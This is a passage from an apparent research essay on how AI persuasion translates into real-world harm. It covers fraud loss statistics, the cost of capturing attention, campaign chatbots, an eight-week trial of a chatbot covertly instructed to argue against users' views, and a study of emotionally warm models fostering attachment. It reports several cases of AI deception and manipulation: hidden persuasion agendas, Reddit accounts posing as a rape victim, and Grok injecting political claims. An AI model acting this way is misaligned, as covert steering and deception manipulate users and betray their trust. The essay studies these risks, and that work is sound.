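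The compounds were using language models daily by late 2024, so recent losses can't all be attributed to people working without AI. Older figures are better evidence of what people can do with scripts alone. In 2023, before language models became a central tool in the compounds, Americans reported losing $4.6 billion to investment fraud of all kinds, which is less than the 2025 figure but still a great deal of harm.

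### Comparing brief and long contact

If persistence matters, frauds that involve weeks of contact should take more from each victim than frauds that involve a single message. The FBI table allows a rough check. Phishing, which the FBI groups with spoofing, uses unsolicited emails, texts and calls that appear to come from a real company and ask for passwords or other personal details. It reaches many people, usually with brief contact. Investment and romance fraud are the categories closest to romance-baiting. The last column shows total losses divided by the number of complaints.

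| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Technical and customer support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

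Phishing accounted for 19% of all complaints and 1% of losses. Investment and romance fraud together accounted for about 10% of complaints and 46% of losses. The average loss per complaint was about 105 times as high for investment fraud as for phishing, and about 36 times as high for romance fraud.

This fits the idea that persistence matters, but it fits less well with the idea that reach alone does, because contacting millions of people does limited damage if each contact leads to little. Phishing generates more complaints than any other crime in the report, and presumably reaches far more people than complain, yet its recorded losses are small.

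### How reporting distorts the comparison

The FBI records each complaint under only one crime type. If a thief empties someone's account using a password stolen by phishing, the loss may be counted in another category, which would understate phishing losses. People can also report a phishing message without having lost anything, whereas few would report an investment fraud that cost them nothing. If only one in ten phishing complaints involved a loss, the average loss among those would be about $11,300, still only about a tenth of the investment figure. The share would have to be about one in 105 to close the gap, so complaints without losses probably don't explain all of it.

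Other biases hide long-contact fraud. In 2025, FBI agents notified 3,780 people that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them hadn't known. Someone who still believes in the relationship and the investment has no reason to complain. Others may stay quiet out of shame after they find out. The FBI estimates that these warnings saved the victims $226 million, or about $60,000 each. If that is roughly right, many of them would have kept losing money without the warning, and a complaint filed partway through the fraud would have understated the harm.

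Reported losses can't easily be corrected for underreporting. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025 (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). That is about 7.1 times the total reported to the FBI. The federation's estimate for losses involving cryptocurrency, $80.7 billion, is also about 7.1 times the reported amount. It seems to have multiplied all reported losses by the same number, so its estimates can't show whether victims of one type of fraud report less often than victims of another.

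Averages are also a poor guide to the typical victim's loss, because a few very large losses raise them. The average loss across all complaints to the FBI was $20,699. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of spam and fraudulent phone calls, cites median losses for 2025 from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, of $1,835 for fraud by phone and $1,000 for fraud by text. Those medians cover different people and mix many types of fraud, so they don't contradict the FBI table, but they suggest that very few victims of any fraud lose $118,500. Both the commission's data and the FBI's show that investment scams cause the largest total losses. The commission recorded $7.9 billion for them in 2025, according to AARP, an American organization for older people.

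### Large losses without a long relationship

Two rows of the table count against persistence as the general explanation. Business email compromise, in which a criminal breaks into or imitates an email account to divert a payment, has the highest loss per complaint but can take very little contact. In April 2025 a city government office in Oregon nearly lost more than $6 million this way, and got the money back only because the receiving bank had already frozen the same account over an earlier fraud. Losses are large because the targets control large sums and were expecting to pay someone. Technical support fraud also cost slightly more per complaint than romance fraud, though it usually takes much less time.

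So the size of the loss, L in the product H = N × e × p × L, depends heavily on how much money the target can move. Anyone with an email address can receive a phishing message, but people who fall for a fake investment have money to invest, and the criminals have often picked them for it. Some of the hundredfold gap between phishing and investment fraud therefore comes from differences between the victims rather than from long contact, and the FBI table can't show how much.

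Comparing one type of fraud with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Between 2023 and 2025, reported losses to investment fraud rose by 89%. The number of complaints rose by 84%, while the average loss rose by only 3%, from $115,500 to $118,500. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in complaints accounts for about 96% of the growth in losses. The pattern for romance fraud is similar but less extreme, with complaints up 30% and the average loss up 10%.

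Harm grew because there were more victims, but that doesn't show that reach caused the increase. The number of victims is N × e × p, so it would rise by 84% whether criminals contacted 84% more people or persuaded 84% more of the people they contacted. A greater willingness to report would also produce the same increase in recorded victims. We can't separate these explanations using the FBI's data, which includes only people who lost money and complained, not those who deleted the first message.

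### The skill behind the script

The way the compounds are organized also gives some support to the case for capability testing. In all 145 insider accounts, senior specialists handled the final stage. Gressel and colleagues explain that syndicates trust it "only to their most skilled operators" because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. The specialists have to improvise, read the victim's mood and answer doubts as they come up, which is close to what persuasion experiments try to measure.

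Suppose, for illustration, that workers are in conversation with 1,000 people, 50 come to trust them, and the specialists persuade 20 of the 50 to pay. If better specialists persuaded 30, harm would rise by half with no extra contacts. Without better specialists, the workers would have to win the trust of 75 people to get the same increase, and each of the extra 25 would take weeks of messages. Persistence makes skill more valuable here because the syndicate has already spent those weeks building trust by the final stage.

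The handover may reflect trust as well as talent. The senior staff also run the fake investment sites and move the money, and a syndicate would want to keep workers it holds by force away from both. The interviews don't show how much each reason matters, or how much more money a good specialist brings in than an average one.

The scripts are another source of skill. Whoever wrote Mila's 24 pages had thought carefully about what would make a lonely investor sympathetic, and hundreds of workers could use the result without having that ability themselves. Senior staff revise the playbooks, and 260 people chatting all day give them plenty of evidence about what works. Hackenburg and colleagues did something comparable when they trained one model on past conversations to choose among another's replies. In both cases, a large volume of contact becomes a source of skill, so reach and capability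 aren't as separate as is assumed in the argument from fraud.

A worker with a refined script, a trained supervisor and a specialist to finish the job is much more persuasive than the same worker alone, which affects what a developer should compare a model with. Google DeepMind's threshold covers only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI, and teams like this already cause harm without it. A model may add little to such an operation if it only outperforms an untrained volunteer in a ten-minute chat, but it might add a lot if it outperforms the specialists.

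### Enough skill, or as much as could matter?

Fraud by ordinary talkers shows that ordinary ability, with a good script, is enough to do great harm. It doesn't show that more ability would add little, which critics also need to show before concluding that capability tests measure the wrong thing. They would need to compare better and worse persuaders doing the same job, and the interviews don't provide that comparison.

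How syndicates spend money and effort is indirect and mixed evidence. In that one division, 87% of the staff work on the early, scripted stages, which suggests that syndicates value extra workers more than extra talent. But they also pay for training and keep improving their scripts, which would be pointless if skill made no difference. Their quotas are harder to interpret, since threats can make people work longer and harder but can't make them more talented.

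The syndicates' choice to use more workers rather than more skilled ones also depends on unusually cheap labour. They trap trafficked workers in debt and keep much of their pay. A business that had to attract persuaders with good wages might hire fewer and better ones. So the compounds show that adding workers was cheaper than adding skill for criminals with access to forced labour, but this might not hold for someone who gets persuasive ability from a model.

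Much of the harm also depends on things that neither a persuasive model nor a longer list of phone numbers supplies. Syndicates need fake investment sites, ways to launder money and protection from the authorities. OHCHR quotes an earlier UNODC finding that "large-scale scam centre operations could not exist without some official complicity". Koroleva reports that the same criminal networks now offer laundering, trafficking and stolen data as services, which a UNODC official compared to corporate franchising.

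The harm also depends on how victims pay. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI, more than half the total. In 3,900 cases where the FBI's recovery team asked banks to stop a transfer, it froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. Two equally persuasive criminals could therefore do very different amounts of harm if banks could stop payments to only one of them.

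### The missing success rates

A measure of how often fraud works per person contacted would settle much of this question, but such measures are rare. *Give and Take* (Liu, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) comes close for cryptocurrency giveaway scams, which promise to send back more than the victim pays in. It combines data from Twitter, YouTube and Twitch with public records of cryptocurrency payments. One in 1,000 scam tweets produced a victim, as did one in 25,000 views of scam livestreams. The scammers took nearly $4.62 million from a few hundred people, an average of at least $4,600 each, without building a relationship with any of them. These rates are per tweet and per view rather than per person, and one tweet may reach nobody or thousands of people.

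More often, researchers can see only one end of the process. *Dial One for Scam* (2016), a study of fake technical support, used visitor data that some scammers had left publicly accessible on their web servers. The researchers counted 1,688,412 internet addresses visiting 142 scam sites in two months, but had to assume what share of those visitors became victims. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) started from the other end, using social media posts, more than 3,200 public abuse reports and about 1,000 news articles. These sources covered people who had already lost money or recognized the fraud, so they don't show how many others ignored the first message.

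No comparable rate seems to exist for romance-baiting, and a single overall rate wouldn't show how much a scam could gain from better persuasion. Two operations could each contact a million people and end up with 100 paying victims, a success rate of one in 10,000. One might get replies from 10,000 people, 1% of whom pay, while the other gets replies from only 200, half of whom pay. A much better persuader could in principle multiply the first operation's takings many times over by getting more of the people who reply to pay. The same improvement could at most double the second operation's takings, and to grow further it would need more people to reply. Outsiders don't know which of the two real syndicates resemble, though syndicates that set daily targets and track results may well know.

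## The case that attention is the limit

Most people ignore most messages from strangers, whether they are political appeals or scams. Some researchers think this explains why AI persuasion has had less effect in the world than laboratory results suggest. In their view, models persuade well once people listen, but few people will listen, so harm stays small until someone finds an easy way to get attention. Like the critics who argue from scripted fraud, they doubt that developers can predict harm by testing how persuasive a model is. They are less worried than those critics, though, because they think attention is hard to get in bulk.

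### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A voter has to receive a political message before deciding whether to accept it. In the product H = N × e × p × L, receiving corresponds roughly to e, the share of contacted people who engage. Accepting corresponds to p, the chance of success with someone who has engaged.

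Suppose 2% of the people a campaign contacts take in its message, and 10% of those accept it. The campaign then persuades 0.2% of the people it contacts. Even if everyone who took in the message accepted it, the campaign would persuade only 2%.

Low reception keeps the total effect small, but because the two steps multiply, it doesn't reduce the proportional effect of skill. Low reception therefore supports the reassuring conclusion only if the total effect is too small to matter and reception is hard to raise.

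### What it costs to persuade a voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of both steps in persuasion, getting people's attention and getting them to accept the message. It criticizes earlier research for measuring only acceptance, and OpenAI for grading one model's persuasiveness mainly by how convincing raters found its messages, because the messages people judge persuasive often aren't the ones that change minds. The paper has since appeared in a political science journal.

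The team ran two experiments with 10,417 people in all. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued by text that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chat and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later.

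The second experiment tested the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet against real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on tuition, restroom use by transgender people, and the minimum wage. The chatbot did no better than the advertisements, and on the full five-point scale it did slightly worse. Both models are now old, and later models beat advertisements in the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues.

To turn these effects into prices, the 2025 paper uses a simple formula:

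cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of people reached who change their minds

For advertisements, the team used a price from political practitioners of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view. The lasting effect in the experiment was 5 points, but participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention. So the team asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive in an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The team used the lowest answer, which reduced the effect to 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views. At 5 cents a view, persuading one person costs $100.

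The team spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Advertising cost $3.63 per conversation, and running the model cost about 5 cents. If the 5-point effect holds, one in 20 of these people changes their mind, which puts the cost at $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to chat brought this down to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, brought it down to $48.

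Almost all of this money buys attention. If the model were free to run, the $74 would fall by only $1.

Attention also limits how many people a chatbot can persuade. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes, an average of 110 per state. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, only 73 wrote two or more messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing it to 130 million American adults would yield 57,000 votes, and they conclude that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale. The gap looks smaller in their own figures, where a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 votes. That is about 0.05% of the people who see the advertisement, compared with 0.04% for the chatbot.

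### How far the prices depend on the assumptions

The table recalculates both prices with one or two inputs changed. The chatbot range runs from Prolific recruitment to unpaid Meta recruitment, except in the last row, which has no recruitment cost.

| Assumption | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $100 | $48–$74 |
| Advertisements keep 14% of their laboratory effect | $7 | $48–$74 |
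| Advertisements and chatbot both keep 14% | $7 | $341–$526 |
| Advertisements cost $8.10 per 1,000 views, the top of Google's range | $16 | $48–$74 |
| The chatbot's lasting effect doubles to 10 points | $100 | $24–$37 |
| Each conversation costs twice as much | $100 | $96–$147 |
| The person is already talking to the chatbot | $100 | $1 |

The published advantage for chatbots depends mostly on the 1% figure. If advertisements keep just over 2% of their laboratory effect, they are cheaper than any of the three chatbot methods. The team didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all, and acknowledges that this may overstate it. Reducing both by the same amount would probably understate the chatbot's effect, because someone who chooses to chat is already paying attention, and inattention must account for much of the reduction for advertisements. But counting anyone who typed a single message as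 having had a full conversation favors the chatbot. If only people who wrote at least twice count, the $53 method costs about $73. Both prices are also calculated as if support for a policy were a vote, but many people who change their minds about tuition will vote as they would have anyway.

Newer models are hard to place in the table because the 2026 comparison measured opinions immediately after the conversation, which leaves no five-week effect to put into the formula. A model with twice the lasting effect would halve the price, but the campaign would still have to find people willing to talk.

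The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the attention view, because a company that slanted its own popular chatbot would not need to buy exposure. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and they expect the risk to grow with use. The $1 figure holds only if a slanted answer to someone who came for help with a recipe works as well as a conversation about politics. An eight-week field experiment on covertly slanted answers, covered in the next section, suggests that it works much less well.

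### The argument from missing effects

Two essays from autumn 2026 argue from what has happened outside the laboratory. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. Simon also notes that in the large British experiments published in *Science*, conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than static messages. If people will read a post but won't chat, a persuader loses roughly a third of the effect measured in conversation, and also loses the people who scroll past without reading.

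Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, the effects should be visible by now. The essay covers only political and social media persuasion, and its main example is the November 2026 US midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

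This is weak evidence about chatbots. People watch an AI-generated advertisement as they watch any other, so it has none of the advantages of conversation. Also, no one knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. A four-point polling error with other causes could easily hide a gain of half a point.

Campaign texting is a better test, because campaigns can count the replies. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters answered its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts.

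Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply. If all 17,000 have a full conversation and the lasting effect is 5 points, the campaign gains 850 supporters, or less than 0.1% of the people it texted, which is too few for any poll to detect. We should therefore expect no visible swing if attention is the limit, but we would also see none if the chatbots were poor persuaders. The reply rate is much better evidence for the attention view than the election result is.

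Few campaigns were using the method. Convos, another texting company, had reached only about half of its target of 100 campaigns by July. But interest was growing. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a West Virginia candidate who used chatbots despite being "personally pretty against AI".

The reply rate is also a poor measure of what AI can do. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when someone answers. Low reply rates therefore mostly reflect how well the humans' opening messages worked. A model might write better ones. But AI might also make texting less effective for everyone, if cheap texting means that each voter gets more messages and reads fewer of them. One Ohio voter was already getting up to five a day.

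Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many operations have used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This fits the attention view well, but the sample includes only operations that OpenAI caught, and the reports began in 2024, when models were weaker.

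Besides attention, Tadepalli attributes the gap to the people who volunteer for experiments, who probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly and who treat the AI as a trusted source. The same concern applies to well-meant uses. According to Wardle (2026), research on using language models to counter false beliefs has relied mostly on short-term attitude changes in controlled trials.

### Replies to the argument

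Linch describes a case of a model persuading people outside the laboratory. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that the same model wrote in the style of the forum, and there the model reached only about the 78th percentile. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that developers' tests can underestimate a model. The accounts also lied freely in ways that ethical experiments don't allow, for instance by posing as a rape victim.

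This is good evidence that models can persuade people who are listening, but poor evidence that they can make people listen, because people go to that forum to hear opposing arguments. Still, it shows that attention isn't equally scarce everywhere, and a persuader can go where people are already asking for advice, company or an argument.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* responds more broadly that a future AI could influence a person's close allies and social media as well as the person directly, and that people might be unable to avoid AI even if they tried. Refusing to answer strangers would then protect nobody. Current campaign chatbots are far from having this kind of influence, so the response is more relevant to how long attention will remain scarce than to whether it is scarce now.

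Part of the disagreement is about what counts as skill. Linch's definition of persuasion includes capturing attention and building relationships, so failing to get attention counts as a lack of skill. Linch places current AI between the median human and the median professional, mainly because its effects in the world look so small. Simon and Tadepalli look at similar evidence and conclude that models are persuasive but few people are listening. A developer could test how well models get attention by having models and humans write opening messages to people who are free to ignore them, then comparing the reply rates. A large improvement from one model to the next would suggest that attention was about to become less of a limit.

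### How people judge political outreach by AI

If people dislike hearing from machines, it might become harder to get their attention as AI outreach spreads. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk to them, using either a human or a chatbot, to either inform or persuade them.

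People judged the chatbot more harshly than a human on almost every measure. On seven-point scales, they rated its outreach as less acceptable by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain, and they thought worse of the organization behind it. But their willingness to talk to the other side was below the midpoint of the scale in both countries, and whether they would be talking to a human or a chatbot made no detectable difference.

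So labelling the messenger as an AI may not reduce e the first time. It may reduce e later, because the chatbot also made people more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns, by 0.38 points in the United States and 0.50 in Britain. If they act on that, each campaign that uses chatbots leaves less attention for the next. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a description, and people may behave differently when they receive a real text.

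Once a conversation starts, an AI label may help the persuader. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments on questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. But Chen and colleagues found that on immigration, Claude was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. People may defend a political view against anyone, but not bother to defend a view about exercise against an AI. Either way, the disclosure that California and North Dakota require of campaign chatbots probably won't make them much less persuasive.

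### Why fraud is different from an election

The evidence for the attention limit is almost all political, and a fraudster can do well at success rates far too low for a campaign. Suppose both can start conversations at the Meta price of $3.68, and one conversation in 1,000 succeeds. Each vote or victim then costs $3,680. If each victim loses $20,000, as in the earlier invented example, the fraudster has $16,320 left to cover weeks of messages, money laundering and profit. After 200,000 conversations, the fraudster has taken $4 million, while the campaign has gained 200 votes, enough to decide only a very close race.

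A campaign also has to persuade people in particular places by a particular date, while its opponents try to win them back. A thief can find victims in any country, doesn't need a majority, and needs the effect to last only until the victim pays. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the effect fell from 13 points to 5 over five weeks. A thief who was paid the same day would benefit from the full effect, while a campaign that persuaded people five weeks before the election would be left with 5 points.

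Low reply rates can even save fraudsters the work of screening targets, because someone who answers an unexpected message from an attractive stranger is likely to be more trusting or more lonely than someone who deletes it. Political campaigns don't get this benefit, because the voters most eager to argue by text may be the ones who have already made up their minds.

Attention still limits fraud in that more replies would mean more victims. But the giveaway scams described earlier took millions of dollars, and investment fraud took billions, although most people presumably ignored them. Fraudsters don't seem to have reached any ceiling on how many people will answer a stranger. Complaints about investment fraud were rising fast up to 2025, and victims' greater willingness to report probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

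## Does longer contact make manipulation stronger?

Longer contact could strengthen manipulation through repetition, relationship or escalation, and it might work through one of them without the others. A romance-baiting victim who hears from the same person every day for two months experiences all three. The fraudster keeps repeating a message, such as how well an investment is doing. The conversation starts to feel like a relationship. Then the requests for money grow, from a small first deposit to a retirement account.

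Two large trials of longer contact had different but compatible results, because they tested different things. One mostly tested repetition, using a chatbot that quietly argued with people for eight weeks and barely changed their opinions. The other tested the effect of a relationship. People talked to a friendly model for four weeks and enjoyed it less over time, yet grew sadder about stopping.

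### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to steer its users could be much less obvious. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well a subtle attempt would work.

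The team emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up to use a general-purpose chatbot it had built. They spent four weeks using the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips, so that it would become familiar. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The team then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks.

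In the covert group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when there was a natural opening. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 people also used the chatbot without the instruction, but at the end they had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

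Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have settled opinions about it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or automation. They also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The team then gave users in every group an economics news story and suggested questions about money. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic, and it came up in about 3.4% of their conversations. The team estimates that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

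The table compares the effects of the two kinds of persuasion. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny.

| Shift toward the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
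| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on the index is only just distinguishable from zero. The 1-point change in support isn't distinguishable from zero at all.

### What a one-point shift would be worth

A small effect can still add up if it reaches enough people. If a company quietly moved 1% of a million users to its side, it would gain 10,000 people. An open persuader with a 21-point effect would need about 48,000 conversations (10,000 ÷ 0.21) to gain as many. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 per conversation through Meta advertisements, and at that price the conversations would cost about $175,000. The company would pay almost nothing, because it already has its users' attention.

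This calculation treats the 1-point estimate as exact, but the interval around it runs from 16,000 people moving the wrong way to 37,000 moving the right way. The index gives a more precise comparison, in which covertly influencing a million users has about the same effect as 95,000 open conversations. So one open conversation had roughly the same effect as covertly influencing ten to twenty users. Velez and colleagues accept that effects this small could matter in a close election.

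The company would also lose goodwill. People in the covert group were more likely than those in the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it, each by 0.113 standard deviations, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They didn't send noticeably fewer messages during the trial, but the team was paying them to keep talking. A company that argued more often or more forcefully would presumably annoy more users.

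### Did the arguments accumulate?

Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. About half of the covert group in the final survey had been in at least one conversation where the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing the average effect by that share (0.034 ÷ 0.51) gives an estimated effect of about 0.068 standard deviations, allowing for rounding, for the people who received an argument. That is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

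People who received more arguments did not change their minds more either. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from before the trial to predict how many opportunities the chatbot would have to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the covert instruction had no larger effect on the first group. The weekly surveys also showed no build-up in the effect over the eight weeks.

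This is weak evidence against accumulation, because the test compared roughly one brief argument with two. The estimate is also so imprecise that the test could have missed a doubling of the effect among people with many openings. People who received any persuasive conversations had about 2.7 on average. The sentences naming basic income typically came to 54 words per conversation, or roughly 150 words in two months. The open conversation contained 212, so the "long" treatment delivered less argument than the short one.

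By that measure, the trial hardly tested persistence. Participants used the chatbot for eight weeks, but most of what they got from it was ordinary help. The result is good evidence about a company that slips an occasional political aside into its answers, but much weaker evidence about someone who brings up the same investment every evening.

Timing also accounts for some of the gap. The team measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many people in the covert group had last encountered the topic days or weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those whose conversations had offered one within a week. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, but the pattern suggests that the effect of each mention faded before the next one.

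A pilot on the same platform shows that a hidden agenda can work when people actually discuss the subject. Before the main trial, Velez and colleagues paid users to talk with the chatbot about social media. The chatbot had secret instructions to argue to some users that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, which was no longer detectable, after about nine. The team had stopped the one-sided instruction by then, so the pilot can't show whether repeating it would have sustained the effect. Older research on persuasive messages suggests that repetition helps at first, then backfires as people tire of it.

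Some features of the main trial probably made covert persuasion easier. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarized issues, and their payments and suggested questions gave the chatbot more chances to persuade than ordinary use would. Other features may have kept the effect below what a determined company could achieve. The team deliberately used a restrained instruction and hadn't trained the models to be more persuasive. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and they had used the chatbot for only four weeks when the arguments began. Because the effect was so small, the team cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

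### Four weeks with a friendly model

The UK's AI Security Institute has studied the effects of personal contact with AI. Its overview *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) describes two years of work with more than 80,000 participants. Much of the institute's best-known evidence comes from short conversations, including the contest between AI and champion debaters, but one of its trials lasted a month.

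*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday, or about 100 to 200 minutes in all. Some participants discussed their feelings and personal lives, and others government policy.

The team varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processes text. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and take an interest in the person. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working even if users asked the model to behave differently. Each participant got one of five settings, from coldest to warmest.

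In the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm models and slowly came to like the cold ones.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Across the month, people with warm models scored 6 points higher than people with cold ones. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week, averaged across all versions, and a little faster with warmer models. Meanwhile, people felt less and less that the model understood them.

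The evidence for a difference in sadness between participants using warm and cold models is strong, but the evidence that this difference grew is weaker. The faster rise with warmer models only just reached statistical significance, and most of the overall rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of the rise may be ordinary sadness about something ending. But the team also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate trial of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once. Participants weren't randomly assigned between the two trials, though both groups came from the same pool.

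Kirk and colleagues tracked whether each participant's enjoyment of the model and sadness at stopping rose or fell. About 45% increased on both, and 23% enjoyed the model less but grew sadder to stop, a pattern the team treats as a sign of dependency. One more person fit that pattern for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm model instead of policy with a cold one.

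Moderately warm models produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest version put people off. This matters for ordinary products because the team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found them getting warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the setting that had the greatest effect.

### Is attachment a route to manipulation?

A person who would miss a chatbot isn't necessarily easier to deceive. Kirk and colleagues didn't have the model ask participants for anything against their interests, so the trial can't show whether attachment would make them agree to such a request.

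In the trial, participants with warm models scored 2.7 points higher on a measure of reliance, which covered acting on the model's advice and wanting to consult it between sessions. The topic made more difference than the warmth, as people who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than people who discussed policy. That gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, and the gap in willingness to share personal information more than doubled, to 9 points. A fraudster who steers a conversation toward someone's private life may therefore gain more than one who acts friendly. What the person reveals could also help with later manipulation, although memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes in this trial.

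After a month with a warm model, participants also moved about 5 points further toward believing that AI really is conscious than those who had cold models. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief when the team asked about it a month later. But people in the month-long trial answered right after their last conversation, so these results don't show that only long contact changes the belief. A single conversation may have had an effect that faded before the team measured it.

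In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion moved people who already trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021. This slightly suggests that trust may matter, but the difference could easily be chance. A chatbot that plans trips and checks facts may earn trust that has little to do with affection.

Researchers also disagree about how strong these attachments are. Gausen, one of the institute's researchers, presented the findings in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), and its summary uses the phrase "addiction-like". Kirk and colleagues are more careful, noting that a higher dose of an addictive substance usually deepens dependence, while the warmest model drove people away. They suggest that time with a chatbot may simply displace better ways to spend it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about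 how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which did not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

### Does heavy use leave people more exposed?

Long contact might also help a manipulator indirectly, by leaving people lonelier or with fewer friends who could warn them. The month of conversations with warm models had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression or anxiety. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy.

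In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and that group also saw more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't detectably change. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the most likely explanation is that they went back to asking other people for help, not that they had escaped an unhealthy bond.

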